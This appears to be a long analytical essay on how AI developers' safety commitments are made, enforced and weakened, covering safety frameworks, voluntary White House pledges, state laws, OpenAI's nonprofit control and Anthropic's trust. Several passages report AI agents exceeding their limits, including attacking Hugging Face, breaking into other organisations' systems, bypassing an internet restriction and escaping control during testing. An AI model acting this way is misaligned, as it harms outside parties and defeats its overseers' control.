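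Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 is looser. It presents its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and says that Google's adoption of them may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. It lets Google decide not to follow them without waiting for a particular event, announcing the decision publicly or meeting a minimum standard.

OpenAI's clause is the easiest for outsiders to check, because releases are public and the company has to announce its response. It also prevents OpenAI from lowering its safeguards all the way to the rival's level. But if the rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI's could still fall very low. If safeguards were scored from 0 to 10, a developer at 8 with a rival at 2 could drop to 3 and remain above its rival, provided it judged that the overall risk had hardly changed. A third developer might then treat 3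 as normal. Anthropic's version 3.0 doesn't need such a clause because its main duties to pause are conditional from the start.

There are good reasons for a clause of this kind. A safeguard that no longer reduces the total danger may be a waste, and a company faced with an impossible rule will probably abandon its policy altogether. But the developer itself judges whether the condition holds, and it has most to gain from a lenient judgment when a competitor is close behind. An independent body could make that judgment instead, or the company could be required to wait some months before lowering its standards.

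### Promises to the White House

Companies also make safety promises to governments. In 2023, fifteen companies gave the White House eight voluntary commitments on AI, and Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks these commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company gives only the staff who need it access to its model weights. The researchers looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two of them separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question, agreed on about 76%, and settled the rest with their co-authors.

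The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which had signed most recently, came last with 13%. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues doubt that the extra time explains the gap, since both groups had more than fifteen months to act.

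Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero. (One passage of the paper gives 22.9%, but the individual scores fit the lower figure.) The next lowest average was 34%, for promises to reward outsiders for reporting flaws, where eight companies scored zero. Only Anthropic showed that it had a programme to detect threats from its own staff. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public safety information with the government, and no company met the standard for helping citizens understand the technology.

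Every company reported what its models could do, but each would have had good commercial reasons to do so anyway. The average score for labelling AI-generated images and sound was 92%, but half of the companies did not make models that produce either, and mostly got the points automatically. The scores are therefore little evidence of how much the promises changed the companies' behaviour. Measuring that would require knowing what the companies would have done without the promises.

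A zero in the study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence that the company had kept its promise. The company may have kept it in private, and keeping systems secure can be a reason to disclose little. But the study shows how little outsiders could verify a year or more after a very public promise. The White House had set up no way to monitor the commitments, and some, such as the promise to "advance privacy", were so vague that it is hard to say what would count as breaking them.

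Google is a clearer case of a withdrawn promise. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* describes how the company promised in 2018, after employee protests, not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. Google removed the promise in 2025, citing competition and a complicated geopolitical situation. Wildeford accepts that the change may have been justified. Google needed no one else's consent to make it, and such withdrawals usually have small immediate repercussions.

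### The pauses of 2026

The events of 2026 are the best evidence that developers will sometimes stop without an outside order. In July, during a security test, a group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had responded by pausing some of its training (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*). Later that month, Anthropic, whose models had broken into the systems of three organisations during badly configured tests, described its own pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

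| What the company held back | For how long |
|---|---|
| OpenAI: trial-and-error training of its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI: its largest planned run of such training | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic: the riskier settings for such training | Several weeks |
| OpenAI: most other work with its most capable models that involved using tools | From late September, until it was confident in new safeguards |
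| Anthropic: the first stage of training its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |

OpenAI began the September pause after an agent in training got around a restriction on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Reuters then reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the company had given up its plan for an October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

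These decisions involved enough sacrifice to count against the view that voluntary restraint is always for show. But they also had an obvious motive apart from any promise, since a company whose agents have just attacked somebody else has to worry about lawsuits, customers and legislators. Anthropic's delay in November is more striking because The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* quotes Amodei as saying that no incident or suspected incident lay behind it. The company used the time to move staff to security work, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues.

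No outside body ordered any of these pauses, and the companies did not present them as duties that others could enforce. OpenAI came closest to an if-then rule in August, when it suspended internal work that did not meet stricter controls after saying it could not rule out that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra would reach the "critical" level in its framework. OpenAI itself assessed the model, chose the controls and decided in September that it could begin a limited release. Anthropic's published duties to delay did not plainly cover its November decision, which Amodei described as proactive.

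The companies also decided when to resume. OpenAI said it would restart the work it had stopped in September once it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Anthropic said it would extend its delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Outsiders cannot use either test to tell whether the company has restarted too soon.

Discretion worked fairly well in these cases, as the delegation model predicts when the decision-maker's bias is small. The cases give less reason to expect it to work under different management, or in a year when stopping would mean losing the lead. Both companies were also slowing down in the same months, which may have helped.

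On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve future ones. In the same essay he recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, so the company was prepared to wait alone for about a sixth to a quarter of the time its chief executive thought best. He said that it might lengthen the wait over time, and even two weeks prevents a new model from starting work on its successor at once. The gap is still a useful rough measure of how much competition can weaken a promise that only one company makes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei writes that safety depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong, and in 2026 they were sometimes willing.

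### When the law enforces a company's own policy

A state can turn a voluntary policy into a legal duty without writing detailed safety rules. California did this with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The law requires the largest frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. A developer that significantly changes its framework must publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about a company's compliance.

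New York's RAISE Act takes the same approach and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois' SB 315 is another state measure for enforcing published policies. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the companies' own frameworks provided a foundation for the laws in California and New York, as well as for the European Union's AI Act. This is roughly the progress from experiment to regulation that Karnofsky had hoped for. (Whether Congress can override such state laws is a separate question about the American constitution.)

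These laws make a policy harder to ignore, but not much harder to change. A developer breaks the law if it skips a test that its current policy promises. If it first rewrites the policy and publishes its reasons, it may be able to skip the test legally. The attorney general can enforce the current policy but cannot restore an earlier one. The laws still have some value, because the company has to disclose the change publicly before acting on it.

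The penalty is small for these companies. A firm with revenue of $10 billion a year takes in $1 million about every 53 minutes. A court case would probably do them more damage than the penalty, through publicity, legal costs and the internal documents it made public.

Courts may also give a voluntary policy some force without a special statute. Wildeford explains that when judges decide whether a company was negligent, they often look at what similar companies do. If most developers test their models for a certain danger before release, a developer that doesn't may find it harder to argue that it took reasonable care, even if it never promised to run those tests.

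Making safety promises legally enforceable gives companies a reason to promise less. Suppose, using invented figures, that a precise safety promise brings a developer goodwill worth $3 million, and there is a one in ten chance that it will later break the promise. If a breach would cost it $1 million in embarrassment, the expected cost is $100,000 and the promise is worth making. If enforcement raises the cost of a breach to $40 million, the expected cost is $4 million, and the developer is better off making a vaguer promise or none. The promises it still makes will be more credible, but there may be fewer of them.

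Anthropic keeps its safety policy separate from its legal compliance documents. It uses "catastrophic risk" in the ordinary sense in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, and notes in a footnote that the legal definitions and duties under SB 53 are in the compliance documents. Anthropic says it wants to keep the policy focused on the measures it considers most important. Calvin complains that Anthropic was the first company to write a second, weaker framework for compliance, with no binding provisions on how it uses models internally.

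Anthropic's reason may well be sincere, since a policy written around statutory definitions could miss dangers the legislature did not think of. Still, keeping the documents separate means readers have to check which one contains a promise before they can tell who might enforce it. A legislature could reduce this problem by setting a minimum standard, so that a company can't escape a duty by leaving it out of its framework. SB 53 mostly specifies which subjects a framework must cover and lets the developer decide how strict to be.

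### Evaluators inside the companies

An outsider with continuing access to a company can learn much more than someone who only reads its published reports. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators, independent specialists who work inside a developer and examine its models and safety practices. The news agency ANI reported that month that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged that his company would do the same (*Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*).

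In October, Anthropic agreed to an independent assessment by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The Straits Times reports that the next month METR published its finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with the help of AI. Altman's pledge will be as easy to check once a named evaluator has agreed access to OpenAI and can publish its findings.

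METR's result also shows why it matters who defines the trigger. Version 3.0 had set its threshold for automated research at a model that could compress two years of earlier AI progress into one. In July 2026, Anthropic revised the definition so that the threshold is not crossed if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if it would be dramatically slower without AI tools. Anthropic reasoned that other factors may be holding progress back, so AI's help need not cause a sudden acceleration. An evaluator can therefore find that AI has nearly doubled the pace of improvement without settling whether the threshold has been crossed.

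Some evidence suggests that part of the policy did come into force. In November, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written article on a Swedish news site, attributed to the Financial Times a report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy shortly before its stock market flotation. The article is weak evidence for anything more specific.

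Someone still has to act on what an evaluator finds. Anthropic's rules for reviewing its Risk Reports usefully bar reviewers from having a financial interest in the company and let them publish criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information, but reviewers can't stop a release. An evaluator would also have a reason to be lenient if the company could dismiss them after an unwelcome finding.

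Later in September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI made a broader set of promises when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* that Trump called it "morally binding". However, it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

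Trump had said he would name someone to oversee the Accord, and on 4 October he chose Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", as Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*. The White House provided no overseer in 2023. An auditor's report would give Clayton something to check, but the Accord gives him no penalty to impose if he finds that a company has broken its word.

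## Nonprofit control at OpenAI: a charter under commercial pressure

OpenAI's managers can rewrite its safety policy, but they cannot by themselves change the purpose of the charity that controls the company. The founders set up the charity, OpenAI, Inc., as a Delaware nonprofit corporation in 2015. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. As the business grew, its leaders weakened the charity's control over it several times.

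### Why charitable assets bind

A charity has no owners. Its directors must use its assets for the purpose in its founding documents, and they may not distribute profits to themselves or anyone else. They can sell an asset, but only for a fair price, and they must use the proceeds for the same purpose. A court may change the purpose if it has become impossible or impractical to carry out, but not because the directors have found a more profitable one.

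Unlike the third party in Schelling's house sale, the people a charity serves cannot sell a release from the commitment, because a state official acts for them. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity" (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). California's attorney general also supervises charities that do business or hold assets there, so both states oversee OpenAI.

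The law protects a charity's money better than its control of a business. When Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer, became a for-profit company in the 1990s, more than $3 billion went to two new charitable foundations, so the public kept the insurer's value but lost control of the company. That may be a fair exchange for an insurer, but if a charity exists to decide how people use a dangerous technology, it is hard to say how much money would make up for losing that power.

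Enforcement is also weak. Members of the public and most donors usually cannot sue a charity for straying from its purpose. State charity offices tend to be small and depend heavily on what charities tell them. A purpose as broad as OpenAI's also makes a breach hard to prove. Sam Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have written that the future is safer if power is broadly distributed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A director who agrees with them can believe that releasing a powerful model widely serves the mission, while another believes it violates the mission.

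The California attorney general may have mixed motives too. The state's AI industry attracted $366 billion of venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and the money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. An attorney general who drove OpenAI out of California would have to justify that to the state's voters.

### From a charity to a capped-profit company

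By 2019, OpenAI needed more money for computing than donors were likely to give. Its board created a subsidiary that could take investment but capped investors' returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in. Anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit, whose board also controlled the subsidiary.

The board could have refused the change but approved it. Neither attorney general publicly objected, although they could have challenged it. The decision was defensible, since a charity without computing power would have had little influence over AGI. But it created a group of investors and employees who would gain if the nonprofit later gave up some of its rights.

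The board tried to use its power in November 2023, when four of the nonprofit's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. No shareholder could overrule them. But Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion, offered to hire Altman and his colleagues, and more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Many employees had expected to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

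The directors had the right to choose the chief executive, but they could not make anyone work for that person. If they had refused to reappoint the one they had dismissed, the charity might have ended up controlling a company with hardly any staff. The attorneys general could do little, because a board may lawfully reappoint someone it has just dismissed.

The episode is weak evidence about whether the board could stop a dangerous release. A law firm's review for OpenAI later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust rather than concerns about product safety. The directors also explained very little publicly, so employees and officials had few reasons to side with them.

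### The attempt to end nonprofit control

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of those affected by its conduct. The PBC would run the business by itself. The nonprofit would receive shares and pay for charitable work in areas such as health care and education.

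By then OpenAI's promises to investors had given it a competing incentive to restructure. Under the terms of a $40 billion funding round in early 2025, the Japanese investor SoftBank could cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI's charitable purpose had no comparable financial penalty or deadline attached to it.

The nonprofit's board supported the plan. Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, had sued to hold OpenAI to its original purpose, but in March 2025 a federal judge declined to block the restructuring before a trial. That left the attorneys general of Delaware and California as the remaining check on the plan. Kathy Jennings of Delaware had opened a review in October 2024. She hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser to examine the deal, and worked with her California counterpart, Rob Bonta.

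In May 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. The Delaware Department of Justice credits "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general, neither of whom had taken OpenAI to court. Their bargaining position was strong partly because a lawsuit could have delayed the restructuring well past the investors' deadline, even if OpenAI had eventually won.

In October 2025, both attorneys general agreed not to object to a revised plan, the recapitalisation, in return for a list of commitments. Bonta claimed that these would ensure OpenAI used charitable assets for their intended purpose and prioritised safety (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had campaigned against the original plan, compares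 the three structures.

| | 2019–2025 | Plan of December 2024 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Over management | None beyond a minority shareholder's rights | Choice of directors; approval of safety and security decisions |
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | On safety and security only |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No special right |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profit above the cap | Roughly 9–19% | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a possible bonus |

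The coalition called the result a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan but said it was still contrary to the charitable mission. Compared with the structure before 2025, the nonprofit gained shares and lost authority. Charity law tends to allow this exchange, although here the attorneys general also preserved part of the nonprofit's authority.

### How the 2025 arrangement works

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the PBC through special Class N shares. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, the Foundation's board alone appoints the PBC's directors, and it can remove them. The PBC also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell most of its assets or create most kinds of new shares with a vote on directors.

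The PBC's directors normally weigh profit against the mission, but on safety and security they may consider only the mission. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has a contractual right to approve the PBC's actions in this area. It can require precautions, "up to and including halting the release of models", even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Nothing in the memorandum lets the committee approve a release that the company's policy forbids, so this is a one-way rule, meaning one that is easy to tighten but hard to loosen.

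The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board but not on the PBC's. The chair can still attend the PBC's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors. The first chair is Zico Kolter.

The terms differ a good deal in how easily OpenAI can change them.

| Term | Who can change it | What California's attorney general receives |
|---|---|---|
| The Foundation's power over directors | The Foundation's board, by giving up its Class N shares or agreeing to weaken them | 21 days' notice of a change of control or a weakening of the shares |
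| The PBC's mission | The PBC, with the Foundation's written approval | 21 days' notice |
| The mission-only duty on safety | The PBC, by amending its certificate of incorporation | No notice period specific to this duty |
| The committee's power to halt releases | The Foundation's board | Advance notice of material changes, with no minimum period |
| The committee's contract with the PBC | The Foundation and the PBC | A prompt copy of any material amendment |
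| The memorandum | OpenAI and the attorney general together | A veto |

In most rows the attorney general gets advance notice but no veto. He could use the 21 days to ask a court to stop the Foundation's directors from breaching their duties, and he can hire experts at the Foundation's expense. The period begins only once OpenAI has supplied all the material facts. Dropping a promised term could also put OpenAI in breach of the memorandum, which the attorney general can enforce in San Francisco Superior Court.

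The memorandum has no expiry date, so each California attorney general, elected every four years, can enforce it or end it simply by signing an agreement with OpenAI. If it ended, the Foundation would still be a charity with the same duties, and Delaware has its own agreement.

Some of the terms are also weaker than they appear. The PBC must publish the OpenAI Charter, a 2018 set of principles that includes a promise to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. Not For Private Gain points out that this promise would be legally binding only if it were in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, and it isn't. OpenAI also hasn't published its definition of a "safety and security" decision. Halting a release clearly counts, but signing a contract for computing power that OpenAI can pay for only by releasing a model on time might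 not.

Shareholders can also remove PBC directors by a two-thirds vote. Those other than the Foundation can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every common share carries one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% against a removal, about 90% of the remaining shares would have to support it. Shareholders could therefore remove a director who put the mission first, but the Foundation would choose the replacement.

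### Who profits from delay, and who doesn't

The Foundation is less clearly independent than Rogoff's central banker, because most of its wealth is in OpenAI shares. It also holds a warrant that will give it more shares if their price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, or about 17% a year. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed when it ought to be cautious.

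The Foundation could remove much of this bias by selling its ordinary shares. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, an opinion article written with Orson Aguilar, Bracy (2026) explains that the Class N shares are separate, so the Foundation could sell its whole 26% stake and still control the board. But it would lose some protection, because without those votes, two thirds of the other shares could remove a director.

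The directors' divided loyalties are a more immediate problem. When the recapitalisation took effect, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the PBC's board, so the Foundation's written approval came from nearly the same people who were asking for it. The attorneys general required these directors to attend yearly training on their two sets of duties. This may help directors who are confused about whom they are serving, but it will do little about a financial reason to be lenient.

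### The first year

The memorandum gave the Foundation a year to have a second director who served only on its board. On 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the board and its Safety and Security Committee. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that there was a meaningful risk of an irreversible loss of control over AI "in the very near term", and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He asked the rest of the world to judge OpenAI by behaviour that outsiders could verify.

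Critics accept that Christiano's appointment met the requirement. But the California text calls for one "current" director besides Kolter to serve only on the Foundation's board. If "current" means someone who was already a director in October 2025, Christiano does not qualify, and an existing director should have left the PBC's board. Delaware's summary of its own terms omits the word and requires only two directors who are not on the PBC's board. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year, objects that nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still sit on both boards. It also alleges that OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras while Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and another director personally owned Cerebras shares.

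The best evidence that the committee has used its power comes from Musk's lawsuit. Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He said nobody had pushed back. OpenAI has not said which models these were or why the committee wanted to delay them, so it is hard to know how much the company gave up.

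The committee's role in the attack on Hugging Face is less clear. The models involved were still in testing, so the committee could not have prevented the attack just by halting a release. It would have had to step in earlier, which its authority over how OpenAI develops models should have allowed. But nobody outside OpenAI knows whether anyone told the committee about the warning signs. Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that on 27 June OpenAI's own responders linked suspicious activity to the tests and advised that the tests did not have to stop. The company resumed the tests on 7 July after agents had crashed an internal server, and the attack followed within days.

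The coalition's audit, which it finished before Christiano's appointment, went through 20 commitments one by one.

| Coalition's verdict | Number of commitments |
|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 |
| Presumed compliant | 8 |
| Partly compliant | 1 |
| Uncertain | 1 |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 |
| Deadline not yet reached | 2 |

The eight presumptions of compliance are more telling than the three suspected breaches. The coalition had found no sign that OpenAI had broken these eight terms, but it could not see the training sessions, the meetings with the attorneys general or the contract that gives the committee its approval right. One suspected breach concerned resources. The Foundation had hired people to give away money, but the coalition found no public evidence that it had any staff to help its part-time directors oversee the PBC.

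Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the division of work differently at the trial. He called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization" and said that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". His description partly reflects staffing, since the PBC employs the safety researchers. But it is an odd description of the Foundation, whose main remaining power is to overrule the PBC on safety.

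OpenAI has mostly answered its critics by pointing to what it is doing. In March 2026 the Foundation named its first senior staff and promised to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, as CNA's *OpenAI's nonprofit arm names leaders, plans to spend at least $1 billion* reported. The coalition welcomed several of these appointments but noted that the sum was less than 1% of the Foundation's wealth, which had grown to nearly $200 billion. OpenAI has also said that the committee is overseeing its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The PBC was due to publish its first annual report on progress towards the mission by late October, and could use it to describe what the committee has done.

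### Two lawsuits

Musk's lawsuit, *Musk v. Altman*, went to trial in spring 2026. It did not undo the new structure, and in September the Foundation still held its Class N shares and the PBC had not amended its certificate of incorporation. But Kolter and Taylor had to answer questions under oath, which gave the public more information about the committee than OpenAI had volunteered.

California Attorney General Bonta himself sued both the Foundation and the PBC on 16 November 2026, in a *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, tested dangerous models without proper oversight, and admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The two statutes cited at the top of the complaint concern unfair business practices and public nuisance. Both also apply to ordinary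 companies, and neither requires a prosecutor to prove that directors betrayed a purpose as broad as benefiting humanity.

The complaint also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than blog posts, other public information and redacted messages. If so, the regular meetings under the memorandum had not given the attorney general the information he needed. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also said OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and published detailed reports on the attack.

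Bonta is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two defendants would owe $400,000 in total. It could count far more violations, for instance one for each customer OpenAI misled. Even so, the requests for court-ordered changes and the surrender of profits matter more. Fining the Foundation is also an awkward way to protect the public, because the money would come out of charitable funds. No court had ruled on the claims when IBTimes UK reported the case.

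### A listing on the stock market

OpenAI has filed initial paperwork to go public. Altman said in September 2026 that the company would not rush (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). In November, Brockman said he expected it to be ready in 2027 (TechCentral.ie, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). Meanwhile, the company was trying to raise about $30 billion privately, at a valuation that could exceed $1.4 trillion.

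A listing requires notice under the memorandum only if it involves a change of control, a new mission for the PBC or weaker Class N shares. Critics want OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's powers and the committee's contract will remain in force after the listing. Bracy and Aguilar's coalition of more than 50 organisations has asked the federal securities regulator to pause the listing or attach conditions to it until OpenAI discloses how these powers could affect investors.

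Disclosure of this kind could strengthen the commitment. Investors who have read that a committee may halt a profitable model, and buy shares anyway, have less cause to complain when it does. But the listing would also add many shareholders who watch the price every day, and employees whose savings depend on the share price. In 2023, employees with shares to sell did far more to defeat the board than any legal challenge did.

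### What Danish foundations can teach

Charitable foundations control several large companies in Denmark. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns a little over a quarter of the drug company Novo Nordisk but has about three quarters of the votes, and the Carlsberg Foundation is in a similar position at the brewer Carlsberg. The Novo Nordisk Foundation used its power in late 2025. After a disagreement over how far to renew the company's board, most of the independent directors left and the foundation's chairman took over as the company's chairman. No mass departure of staff reversed the decision. But the foundation was reacting to poor commercial results, so its interests were much closer to the other shareholders' than they would be if a foundation wanted to hold back a profitable product.

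*Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Thomsen and Rose, 2004) found that foundation-owned companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange performed at least as well as others. Economists once expected such companies to do badly, because no owner stands to get rich by making them efficient. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) found that they also borrow less, replace their managers less often and survive longer.

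It is hard to tell how much of this the foundations caused, because founders are more likely to leave a company to a foundation if it is already successful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 of 1,000 companies are strong and have a 40% chance of surviving for forty years, while the other 800 have a 10% chance. If founders give 50 of the strong companies to foundations, about 40% of those will survive, compared with about 15% of the rest, even if the foundations make no difference. Many Danish foundations also exist partly to keep the company alive, whereas OpenAI's mission might one day require it to stop competing.

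Hansmann and Thomsen's *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* avoids part of this problem because it compares companies with the same kind of owner, more than a hundred Danish companies owned by foundations. Those that kept more distance between the foundation's board and the company's managers tended to be more profitable. The study still measures success by profit, and well-run companies may find it easier to keep that distance. But if distance helps a foundation judge a company's business, it probably also helps it judge the company's risks, which would favour moving more of OpenAI's nine shared directors off one board or the other.

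## Anthropic's trust: a lock with a planned way out

Unlike OpenAI, which started as a charity and took on investors later, Anthropic had investors from early on. Its founders did not want the company to simply follow the investors' interests, so they created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small outside body with the power to elect most of the company's directors. The lawyers who designed the trust made it hard to undo, but left shareholders a way to do so without the trustees' agreement.

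### How the trust works

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC) whose mission is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. PBC status lets directors consider that mission but gives them no incentive to do so. As Anthropic explained when it announced the trust, only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, and companies often pay directors in shares. Anthropic created the trust to try to make directors answer to people other than stockholders as well.

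*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, describes the arrangement, which the three drafted as the company's outside lawyers. Trustees usually manage property for particular people, but Delaware also allows a "purpose trust", whose trustees pursue a purpose instead. Anthropic's trust is of this kind and has the same purpose as the company. It has five trustees, who serve one-year terms and have no financial interest in Anthropic. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have elected new ones themselves, though they must first consult the company's directors and chief executive.

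The trust's power comes from a class of shares, Class T, which has hardly any financial value but lets the trust elect and remove directors. At first the trust could elect one of five directors. That number was to rise to two and then three as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic said it started small because it wanted to be able to correct an experimental structure and because it thought a young company works best with few people to satisfy.

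Like Rogoff's central banker, the trustees have different priorities from the people they are meant to restrain, but they are one step further from the decisions because they choose directors, who oversee the managers who decide what to release. Anthropic expected the trust to concentrate on extreme events rather than intervene in ordinary business. For example, the trust could make sure the company's leaders have reason to check future models for catastrophic risks even if that means reaching the market second.

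The trustees can request information from the company, which can refuse in some cases, for instance to protect customers' secrets. The trust agreement allows the trust to be enforced by the company and by groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. The enforcers that Morley and colleagues name are largely the people the trust is supposed to restrain, whereas at OpenAI state attorneys general act for the public.

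### The amendment rule before the listing

The trustees and the stockholders could agree to change the trust. The trustees and the directors could also do so, but only until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board. After that, the trustees would have been choosing most of the directors whose approval they needed, which may be why this option ended then.

Stockholders could also change the trust against the trustees' wishes if enough of them agreed. Anthropic called this a "failsafe" but did not at first say how many votes it required. ailabwatch later obtained the company's charter from the state of Delaware and published the relevant parts, including the figures, in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. The voting requirements rose one year after the "final phase-in date" of November 2024.

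| Route | Before the anniversary | From the anniversary onwards |
|---|---|---|
| Separate votes by founders and investors | A majority of the founders' voting common stock, a majority of the Series A preferred stock, and a majority of the votes of all other voting preferred stock | At least 75% of the founders' voting common stock, at least 50% of the Series A preferred stock, and at least 75% of the votes of all other voting preferred stock |
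| One vote of all voting stock | At least 75% of the votes | At least 85% of the votes |

(Investors receive preferred stock in funding rounds, and Series A was an early round. The single vote left out the trust's own Class T shares.)

Stockholders could use either route, but changing the trust's rights in the charter also required approval from at least 75% of the board. After the threshold for the single vote rose from 75% to 85%, holders of slightly more than 15% of the votes could block it, down from slightly more than 25%. They couldn't necessarily block the other route, which depended on how the votes were spread among the groups.

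The board requirement became more useful to the trust as it elected more directors. On a full board of five, a 75% vote takes four directors. If the trust has chosen only one director, the other four can approve an amendment alone. If it has chosen two, at least one of those two must agree, and if it has chosen three, at least two of them must. The trust can also replace the directors it chose, so it could remove a director who planned to vote to weaken the trust, if it found out in time.

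### Should a lock tighten with age?

Morley and colleagues explain that the required supermajority grows as experience accumulates and the company's technology becomes more powerful. In the delegation model's terms, they expected drafting error to shrink and the harm from bias to grow, both of which favour a tighter rule later. The opposite view is that a lock should be tightest when the temptation to break it is greatest, even if the lock is new.

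An example with invented numbers shows when each view is right. Suppose that in the trust's early years there is a 20% chance that it needs a repair and a 5% chance that stockholders try to weaken it for money. Later, the chance of needing a repair falls to 5% and the chance of an attempt to weaken it rises to 30%. A loose threshold allows both kinds of change and a tight one blocks both. Blocking a needed repair or allowing the trust to be weakened counts as a loss of 1.

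| Threshold | Expected early loss | Expected later loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always loose | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Always tight | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Loose, then tight | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The designers' plan does best here because the temptation to weaken the trust comes late. If the early chance of an attempt to weaken it were 30%, a tight threshold would be better from the start. The same would be true if weakening the trust did ten times as much harm as missing a repair, because the early loss under a loose threshold would then be 0.5.

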